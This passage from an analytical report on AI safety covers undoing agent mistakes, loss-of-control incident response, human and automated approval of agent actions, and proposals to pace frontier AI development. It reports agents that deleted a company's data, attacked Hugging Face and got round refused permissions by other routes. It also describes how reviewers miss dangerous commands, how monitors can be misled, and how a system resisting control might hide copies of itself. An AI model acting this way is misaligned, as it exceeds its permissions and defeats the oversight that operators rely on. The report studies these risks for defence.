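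Restoring an old version can also destroy good work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a second writer edited it, and the researchers then restored the original. This erased the second writer's edit every time. A more careful method compared the saved original with the later versions and removed only the agent's edit, provided the two edits were in different paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it left the decision to a person. Similarly, a pharmacy that restored last night's entire database would lose today's orders. It needs a record of each merge so that it can reverse only the wrong ones.

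A refund is a compensating action. It returns the customer's money, but she may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that organise such repairs. SagaLLM plans a counteraction for each step before the work begins and, if the work fails, carries out the counteractions in reverse order. STRATUS keeps a list of completed steps that a separate "undo agent" can reverse. The order of reversal can matter. If the agent merged two accounts and then charged the combined one, the pharmacy should refund the charge before it separates the accounts. The approach assumes that every step has a workable counteraction, which is not true of sending a message that someone has since read.

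Neither restoration nor compensation can fix some effects. People who have read a stranger's medical details cannot be made to forget them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. If the merge removes an allergy warning and a customer takes the drug as a result, money will not undo her injury. Only safeguards that act before the harm can help in these cases.

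Shu and Wei propose that AI systems should not be allowed to make decisions that would be extremely costly to reverse, such as shutting down critical infrastructure. They would also bar AI systems from directly controlling critical resources or expanding their own powers without outside approval. They argue mathematically that these limits would keep people in charge even if the systems sometimes make mistakes, but they have not tested the limits in an organisation. Extending the ban to every irreversible action would be far stricter. If the draft labels above are roughly right, people would have to approve the use of more than half of the tools that change anything, which would cause delays.

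### When a backup gives no protection

A backup is useful only if it survives whatever destroys the original. If an agent can delete both with the same token, as at PocketOS, one mistake can destroy both, and more copies under that token would not help. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of a fire or hardware failure, and Abdelwahab reports that it now delays the deletion of backups as well. The pharmacy should keep at least one copy in an account the agent cannot access, retain it for longer than an error is likely to go unnoticed, and practise restoring from it.

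The backup also has to include all the data needed to resume the work. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested coding agents on a task whose progress was stored in a database outside the version-control system, which tracks changes to code. Agents that resumed from a complete snapshot of the machine succeeded in four of five attempts, while those that had only the source code failed all five. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if operators restore the files but leave programs running, the information in the programs' memory no longer matches the files.

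Something must also trigger the restoration. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that saved a snapshot before each command that might cause damage. Saving a snapshot lengthened a typical software installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. In a small test, the prototype restored the earlier state after all 20 failures. But it restored the snapshot only if the command reported an error, and discarded it otherwise. A wrong merge produces no error, so the pharmacy would lose its saved copy just after the mistake.

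Operators can also restore the agent itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's accumulated information, which operators can always roll back, and its changes to the world, which they can reverse only in part. Rolling back only the information can do new harm, because the agent may repeat a payment it no longer has a record of making. Ordinary software guards against this by attaching the same identifying code to a repeated request, so the bank can reject it. But an agent writes the request afresh, so the code may not match, as Wang and colleagues explain in their study of failed runs.

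In that study, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. Almost none of the runs touched outside systems, so they provide little evidence about recovery from harm like that at PocketOS. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works covered rollback and none measured recovery.

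### When nobody controls the system

All of these safeguards depend on someone still being able to control the agent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers what to do when no one can. It adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack probably does not meet this definition, because Hugging Face ended the intrusion and OpenAI could deactivate its model.

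If regaining control is extremely costly, governments and companies need a plan for stopping the system, removing the threat and recovering. If regaining control is impossible, only earlier preparation can help. For example, power stations could keep a physical shutdown that people control, and autonomous machines could require an authorisation that their hardware enforces. Gruetzemacher hopes such measures would turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones. In an impossible case, people would have to live with the outcome indefinitely, though they would not necessarily go extinct.

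Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance among the serious cases. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another faster than people can supervise them, as trading programs do in a flash crash. An automatic circuit breaker suits this case because the danger usually ends when the systems lose contact with one another. A system that works against human control may hide copies of itself and wait. Officials would have to escalate deliberately and keep each restriction in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

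Both kinds of response come in three levels of severity.

| Level | What the response disrupts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | One facility at most | Isolating a system, automatic kill switches |
| Class 1 | Parts of critical infrastructure | Cutting network connections, closing groups of data centres |
| Class 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Shutting down power or industrial production |

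A Class 2 response could harm billions of people by interrupting supplies of food, water and medicine, so it would make sense only against an even greater danger. Nobody has tested this scheme in a real loss of control. The hardest step may be identifying the kind of incident, since a system resisting control could look like one that is merely faulty. If officials mistook resistance for an accident and quickly restored the connections, they could lose the advantage they had gained.

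### Backups for essential services

Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening supplies of food, medicine and power. This would protect people during both an AI failure and an emergency shutdown, as would the fallback services that Perez proposes. Officials would also be more willing to order a shutdown if they expected it to do less harm.

Gruetzemacher considers such preparation politically easier than slowing AI development. That seems right for measures that would be useful anyway, such as backup power for hospitals, which also helps in a storm. It would be harder to win support for larger reserves that are useful only in a rare disaster.

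Societies also have to adapt to abilities that have already spread. The best models with published weights trail the strongest closed ones by roughly three to twelve months, depending on the ability. A dangerous ability that only a few companies control today may therefore be available to anyone within a year, and users could remove any safeguards on it.

At that point, protecting the likely targets is more useful than trying to restrict the model. Software makers can repair flaws faster, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and banks can confirm unusual payments by calling a number they already have. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses. But organisations adopt them at very different speeds, and a small hospital may take years to replace equipment that no longer receives security updates. The months before an ability spreads help such a hospital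 only if someone warns it and it has the money and staff to act.

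## Can delays on an AI system's actions replace limits on its capability?

Some useful delays last minutes or days rather than months. A company can slow an agent down, postpone its actions, or make it wait for a person's approval. If such delays reliably stopped harmful actions, there would be less reason to limit how capable AI systems become.

### Rate limits, holding periods, approvals and keys

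Suppose the online pharmacy limits the agent to 100 merges an hour, and its staff need a day to notice that some are wrong. By then the agent will have made about 12 wrong merges, instead of the 100 it would have made without the limit. But the whole job will take more than eight days.

A holding period postpones each action without reducing the number of actions. The pharmacy could delay every merge by three days and email the customers, who could object in the meantime. This helps only if someone can spot a mistake and cancel the action before the hold ends. The delays of a third of a millisecond on some stock exchanges are far too short for that.

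Programmers already use holding periods for software updates. Most programs rely on packages of code written by outsiders, and attackers sometimes hide malicious code in a new version. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) reports that Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, now waits until a version has been public for three days. Security fixes are exempt, because delaying them would leave known flaws open. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 attacks, in which malicious versions of several popular packages disappeared within hours. The security company Datadog estimates that even a one-day hold would have blocked the spread of malicious versions of Axios, one of these packages. But the hold works because other people examine the new version in the meantime, whereas a company that delays its own agent's actions has to provide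 the reviewers itself.

An approval requirement holds an action until a person agrees to it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on how easily people could undo each action and how much damage it could do. For the most serious actions, a company can require two people to approve, so that one person who has been bribed or deceived can't authorise them alone. It can also require someone to turn or touch a physical key, which an agent can't do even if it has stolen a password.

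### What reviewers catch and miss

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

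Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People might guard their own data more carefully. But independent experiments also found that reviewers miss a lot.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40 per cent of these overreaching actions. The figure falls to 32 per cent without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. But 12 of the 34 participants who had to approve every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

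Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose to allow such actions, forbid them or be asked each time. This group did worse, letting through 60 per cent of the unrequested actions. They chose to be asked in 81 per cent of their rules, but when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time.

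Checking finished work is also difficult. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes made errors the available tests did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these errors. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they were confident or very confident that the code was right, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not have helped much. A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught half of the hidden errors in the task right after the failure, but only one in 11 when a task without errors came in between, though that last figure comes from just six people.

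Part of the problem is that reviewers may not see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

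If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25 per cent. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because both would see the same unclear request. Anthropic's experiment hints at this, since the human testers caught only six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 commands that its automated reviewer missed. Requiring two approvals therefore protects better against one corrupt or deceived employee than against a mistake that is hard to see.

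An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests sending them deliberately wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they approve nearly everything, the agent is in practice unsupervised, regardless of the company's policy.

### What the waiting costs

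OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it needs no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but an automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions, so it had to ask the user only three times.

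Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, and at that pace 720 approvals would take 96 minutes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who found a hidden error spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Spending an extra five minutes on each of the 720 approvals would add 60 hours. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but few companies would pay for 60 hours of checking to find a handful of bad actions.

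The agent also has to wait until someone is free to look. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) gives a simple model of the average time per case. If the automated work takes L, a share q of cases goes to a person, and the person takes W to respond, then

average time = L + qW

Suppose L is one minute and W is 30 minutes. If 7.2 per cent of actions need approval, as in OpenAI's sample, the average is about 3.2 minutes. If 0.8 per cent need it, the average is about 1.2 minutes. Here, the share of actions sent to a person affects the average far more than the agent's speed does.

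Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by AI agents and found that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The draft labels in the previous section suggest that more than half of the tools that change anything may be able to cause irreversible effects, but agents seem to use them that way rarely. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions may therefore interrupt agents much less often than it first appears. However, Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions one at a time, so the study would miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps.

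Waiting also uses up computing capacity. Choi and Joshi (2026) found in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* that keeping many paused agents in a processor's fast memory reduced the work it completed for other users by up to 41 per cent. Removing the agents avoided this but increased the time each took to resume from 0.07 seconds to about 0.7, which hardly matters after a half-hour wait. These tests used artificial waiting times. An agent can also do other work while it waits, as *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes.

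Perhaps the most serious drawback is that people stop using the protection. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits, or write rules that allow almost any command. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off. Experienced users let it work without any approvals in over 40 per cent of sessions, and newer users in about 20 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. This indicates that many had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which can work only if the harm develops slowly.

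Automated review avoids most of these drawbacks, but it can't guarantee safety. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead their reviewer, and they warn that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Luuk's case for limiting control first

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues that governments and companies should restrict what AI systems can do and know before trying to restrict their intelligence. The argument depends on how Luuk defines these terms.

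Control is the set of actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. Knowledge is the relevant information it can reach without running experiments or gaining new permissions. Intelligence is how well it chooses which ideas to test, compared with another system that has the same knowledge and computing budget. A system that succeeds because it has read a secret manual has more knowledge, but isn't more intelligent. Luuk combines the three, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into a measure of what a system can achieve:

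competence = IKC + KC + C

If intelligence, knowledge and control all equal 1, competence is 3. Halving intelligence reduces it to 2.5, halving knowledge to 2 and halving control to 1.5. Control has the largest effect because it appears in every term of the formula, which Luuk calls an accounting device rather than a measured law. The support for the formula comes from examples. Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, however brilliant he was, because he lacked the mathematics and observations of later centuries. Rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they controlled a state.

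Luuk then asks how much faster a more intelligent system could make discoveries. A searcher with intelligence b picks the best available idea with probability b, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas is productive, the chance of picking a productive one is b + (1 − b)r. The advantage of a better searcher, b1, over a worse one, b2, is therefore

M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

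With b1 = 0.9, b2 = 0.1 and r = 0.1, M is 0.91 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.8. If every idea is productive, the better searcher has no advantage. As productive ideas become rarer, M rises toward 0.9 ÷ 0.1, which is 9. For these two searchers, M can't exceed 9 however hard the problem is. If the worse searcher had an intelligence of 0.009 instead of 0.1, the limit would be 100.

Luuk tested this in a simulation with six scenarios, running each 100 times at five levels of intelligence. Simulated searchers tested ideas, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Each test took one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, one digital and one physical, ten key ideas also needed authorisation, which multiplied their testing time by 20 in the digital scenario and by five in the physical one. The table compares an ordinary searcher (intelligence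 0.1) with a highly intelligent one (0.9).

| Scenario | Ordinary searcher's time | Intelligent searcher's time | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no added useless ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
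| Physical with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the digital case, authorisation delays cut the advantage from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that such delays are especially effective against highly intelligent systems, which otherwise waste little time.

### Does a smaller advantage mean less harm?

The conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone, because adding the same delay to two different times always brings their ratio closer to 1. If one courier takes 10 minutes and another takes 90, the first is 9 times as fast. If both then wait 40 minutes at a gate, the first is only 2.6 times as fast overall, but the wait hasn't made either parcel safer.

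In Luuk's digital case, the delays added more time for the ordinary searcher (about 56 units) than for the intelligent one (41). Even with the delays, the intelligent searcher finished well before the ordinary one did without them. All the searchers also ended up with about the same capabilities, because authorisation in the model is always granted eventually. In practice, an approval step is useful mostly because reviewers can refuse requests, and the experiments above suggest that they often approve things they should refuse.

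Lowering intelligence had a larger effect than adding delays in this simulation. It raised the time in the digital case from 10.5 to 90.3 units, while the delays raised it to 51.5. That doesn't prove that limits on capability work better, since Luuk chose both the length of the delays and the gap in intelligence. Delays about twice as long would have had roughly the same effect as lowering intelligence.

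The model also leaves out competition between developers. If one company accepts authorisation delays and its rival doesn't, the rival's system gets there first, in 10.5 units rather than 51.5. Delays on actions therefore need wide compliance to hold back dangerous capabilities, much as limits on development do.

The searchers in the model also cannot avoid a delay, whereas real agents sometimes find a way round an obstacle, as in the PocketOS and Hugging Face incidents. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused an agent several permissions, but it continued by another route. A more intelligent system would probably be better at finding such routes. If so, intelligence and control cannot be adjusted independently, and the same delay would protect less as systems become more capable.

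### Can limits on intelligence come in time?

Luuk accepts that lowering an AI system's intelligence slows progress in every scenario, but thinks anyone who relies on it faces a dilemma. If the system improves itself very quickly, no operator can reduce its intelligence fast enough, so people must limit its control beforehand. If it improves slowly enough for people to intervene, limits on its control and knowledge also have time to work.

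This is a good argument against trying to reduce the intelligence of a system that is already running. But limits on development, such as compute caps and waiting periods for new models, apply before a dangerous system exists. In the fast case, Luuk allows people to prepare limits on control in advance but considers limits on intelligence only after the system has started to improve. If people can prepare both, the speed of later improvement is an equally strong reason to prepare each of them early.

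The slow case is also less decisive than it looks, because having time to apply limits on control doesn't ensure that they will be good enough, and people could use the same time to apply both kinds of limit. Luuk writes that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligent AI would find, limits on control would ultimately be futile, and the only remaining protection would be to make sure the AI doesn't want to cause harm. People could also protect themselves by not building such an AI yet.

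Luuk has stronger objections to limiting intelligence. Weakening a system makes it less useful, so developers have a reason to resist, and someone else may build the stronger system anyway. Limits on intelligence also don't protect against a mediocre agent with too much access, like the one that deleted PocketOS's data.

### Purely digital settings

Luuk's case is strongest when a system would need physical experiments to become dangerous. Even a perfect searcher took 902 units of time in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk concedes that software can run its experiments at computer speed, and that limits on control can't stop an agent that bypasses them and acts before anyone responds. Examples include rapid financial transfers and changes to cloud services using stolen credentials.

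This is a large exception, since software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's study. Luuk proposes to "put physics in the loop", for instance by requiring several people or a physical key to authorise critical digital actions. A key would have protected PocketOS's database however capable the agent was, if Railway had required one for every way of deleting a volume. Requiring a key is practical for deleting a live database, which a company seldom needs to do, but not for the thousands of small changes that coding agents make every day. A capable system might do serious damage with those changes alone.

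## How would slowing AI development work, and how much time would it buy?

If delaying an agent's actions protects less as AI becomes more capable, another option is to develop more capable systems more slowly. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any model more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. No such pause took place, and by 2026 most proposals were to slow development rather than pause it.

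### From a pause to pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study such behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

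By the summer of 2026, models were far more capable and companies were using them to build their successors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. By then, its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. In July the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, recommended that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

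Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

In September Amodei went further and argued that companies should slow down now. His reasons were recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan would place outside evaluators inside each company, set common limits for companies in democratic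 countries, and seek an understanding with other governments. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for US legislation but still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

The main fear behind these proposals is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of ordinary progress take months. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates a 60 per cent chance that an explosion driven entirely by better software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. But an explosion may come later than such models predict. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* notes that these models omit how hard it could be to divide research among millions of AI workers and combine the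 results.

### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes that the waiting period for a significantly more capable model should last 60 to 90 days, and that a government agency could lengthen it. If a company finished training a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would last until 30 April. In the meantime the company could test the model and sell access to it, but its researchers could use only older models to help develop the next one.

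Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August, includes a much longer delay. Companies could internally use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give outsiders time to find its faults. The rule would also postpone when a model could sabotage AI research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

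A waiting period slows development most if AI does much of the research. If AI contributes little, the rule causes little delay, so even people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming might accept it.

To check compliance, auditors would have to look at what a new model has been doing, decide whether it counts as AI research, and look for ways around the rule. Lifland (2026) gives some examples in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. A company could run the new model on computers the auditors don't know about, let an outside customer use it for research and bring back the results, or use a rival's public model instead. The trigger is another weak point, because if only a "significantly" better model starts the waiting period, a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

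### Compute caps with audited disclosure

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a compute cap that applies all the time, not just after a warning sign. They illustrate it with a hypothetical company.

| Use of computing power | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
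| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would log every job on its computers, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. People and AI models would then sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Research that improves both safety and capability would count toward the cap.

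The line between safety research and capability research is hard to draw, so a company could label capability research as safety work. The AI Futures Project's August proposals address this by requiring companies to publish almost all the results and code from the computing power they report as safety research. A company that used that computing power to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Some safety researchers would then avoid working with their company's most advanced models for fear of revealing secrets, so auditors could approve exceptions to the publication requirement.

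In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with extra measures. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15 per cent could actually be using 21 per cent.

How much a cap slows research depends on how much research relies on computing power. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is under half, because a company with more productive researchers also has reason to buy them more computers. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

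software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Cutting the share of computing power from 66 to 15 per cent would multiply progress by (15 ÷ 66)^0.45, or about 0.51, if research labour stayed the same. In practice labour would also fall, because the AI systems doing research run on the same computers.

In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) conclude that compute caps are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does more of the research.

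### Approval that depends on a safety argument

Under a third kind of rule, a company must give outside auditors a safety case, which is an argument that a new model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it answers their concerns.

Under this system, a company with a safe design could move quickly, while one that caught its model misbehaving would have to fix the problem before continuing. A waiting period or a compute cap would slow both companies equally. In August the AI Futures Project considered a well-run version of this system the ideal, and suggested that the government could set a maximum risk, such as 1 per cent a month.

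Even that limit would be extremely loose. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk of an AI takeover every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one caused a takeover would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent. The group suggested, as an example, that the United States might be able to reduce the risk from 75 per cent at full speed to around 40 per cent without falling behind China. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

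By November the group was more sceptical. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them for approval, and might approve dangerous models. They could also favour one company over another, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. It is easier to check whether a company has exceeded a compute cap.

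### A full pause

A pause stops the development of more capable models altogether. The AI Futures Project's simplest version would require companies to use all their working computers to serve customers, leaving none for training or experiments. Auditors would have much less to interpret than under a partial cap. A company could still prepare training data before the pause began, and its staff could keep looking for ways to run existing models more cheaply.

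In August the group described a pause mainly as a stopgap until other rules were ready. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) now wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

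A pause agreed between countries would be harder to verify than one within a single country, because a government that wanted to cheat could tamper with its own data centres. If nobody had prepared better ways to verify the pause, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. Leicht would instead combine limits on resources, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. Each has practical problems, and Leicht considers resource limits fairly easy to game. But Leicht expects politicians to want to slow AI down soon, whether or not anyone has worked out how. Without a better option, they may shut down a company or ban new models.

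### How much time each measure would buy

The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to estimate how far several of these measures would delay particular milestones.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
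| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15 per cent compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The compute cap figure is a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean. The others are medians from Lifland, meaning that the model's delay was longer half the time and shorter half the time. Lifland stresses that the range around the waiting-period figures is wide. The estimates for the 60 to 90-day period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The 14-day figures assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

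The waiting periods delay the automation of AI research by roughly their own length, and the automation of white-collar work by nearly twice as much. A likely reason is that the delays accumulate, since researchers who have to work with older models take longer to produce the next model, which in turn delays the one after that.

Anthropic's six-week delay has such a small effect because the company postponed only a model's pretraining, the long first stage of its training. Its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the postponed model will benefit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that such improvements multiply what the same computers can achieve by about 3.5 each year. At that rate, the computers would achieve about 16 per cent more after six weeks and nearly twice as much after six months. Lifland calls the build-up of unused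 improvements a "software overhang", and thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the modelled 2 to 3 days.

Lotz reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was meant for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic gets the full six weeks for that work before training begins, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later than they would have without the delay.

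All of these estimates depend on a model that has changed a lot. The December 2025 version, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. The group members' own median forecasts for that milestone, as of August, ranged from 2027 to 2030. Both the revision and the spread are much larger than any delay in the table. But errors in the dates may partly cancel out, because each delay is the difference between two forecasts from the same model.

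Errors about what drives progress would not cancel out this way. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth of computing power also halves growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, so software alone could not drive rapid progress. If that model is closer to the truth, limits on computing power would still work well, but waiting periods would probably matter much less.

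### Should the slowdown start early or late?

Westover compares a system of safety cases to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected. A dangerous model can also be stolen even if the company that built it decides not to release it. And if companies stop only at the last moment, governments will have little time to negotiate an agreement.

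But a slowdown can also come too early. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that time is most valuable in a "critical window", when models are advanced enough for researchers to study the danger but not yet advanced enough to cause it. A six-month pause before this window delays it by six months without lengthening it. The pause may even shorten the window, because better chips and software accumulate in the meantime and progress jumps ahead when the pause ends.

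A constant compute cap has a similar weakness. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that most of the delay from such a cap comes while models are still relatively weak. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends combining a gradually rising cap with a tax on research computing, so that governments can adjust the pace as they learn more. The slowdown would have to continue through the critical window.

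This would also answer much of Westover's objection, since the slowdown would begin before the danger is close. The remaining disagreement is about how much to slow down now, which depends on how near the window is. In August, the AI Futures Project's members disagreed about whether to slow down sharply right away, but they agreed on starting with moderate limits so that companies and auditors could learn how to apply stricter ones.

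### Would China gain?

If American companies alone slow down, Chinese companies may catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American methods and training on the output of American models. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow China too, but a compute cap that delayed American development by a year could use up most of that one-year margin.

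*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States' lead over China in months matters less than its lead in computing power. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Suppose China has one unit and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. American companies could use the extra computing power to run far more AI workers and defences, or to speed up research again if China came too close.

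More computing power also makes research faster, but not proportionally. Parrack estimates that an American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival would do research about 1.9 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also suggests that the gap in computing power is large. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

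According to Parrack, pacing might not delay companies much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. Pacing would also give American companies time to improve their security, which matters because their lead is worth little if a foreign government can steal the latest model.

Parrack's case is convincing as long as America's advantage in computers lasts. It would weaken if China obtained many more advanced chips, or pooled all its computers in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. The case also concerns national advantage, and if China does not slow down, a Chinese company could build the dangerous system that American companies had postponed. For this reason, Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level will probably require an international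 agreement.

### Would other companies gain, or would incumbents?

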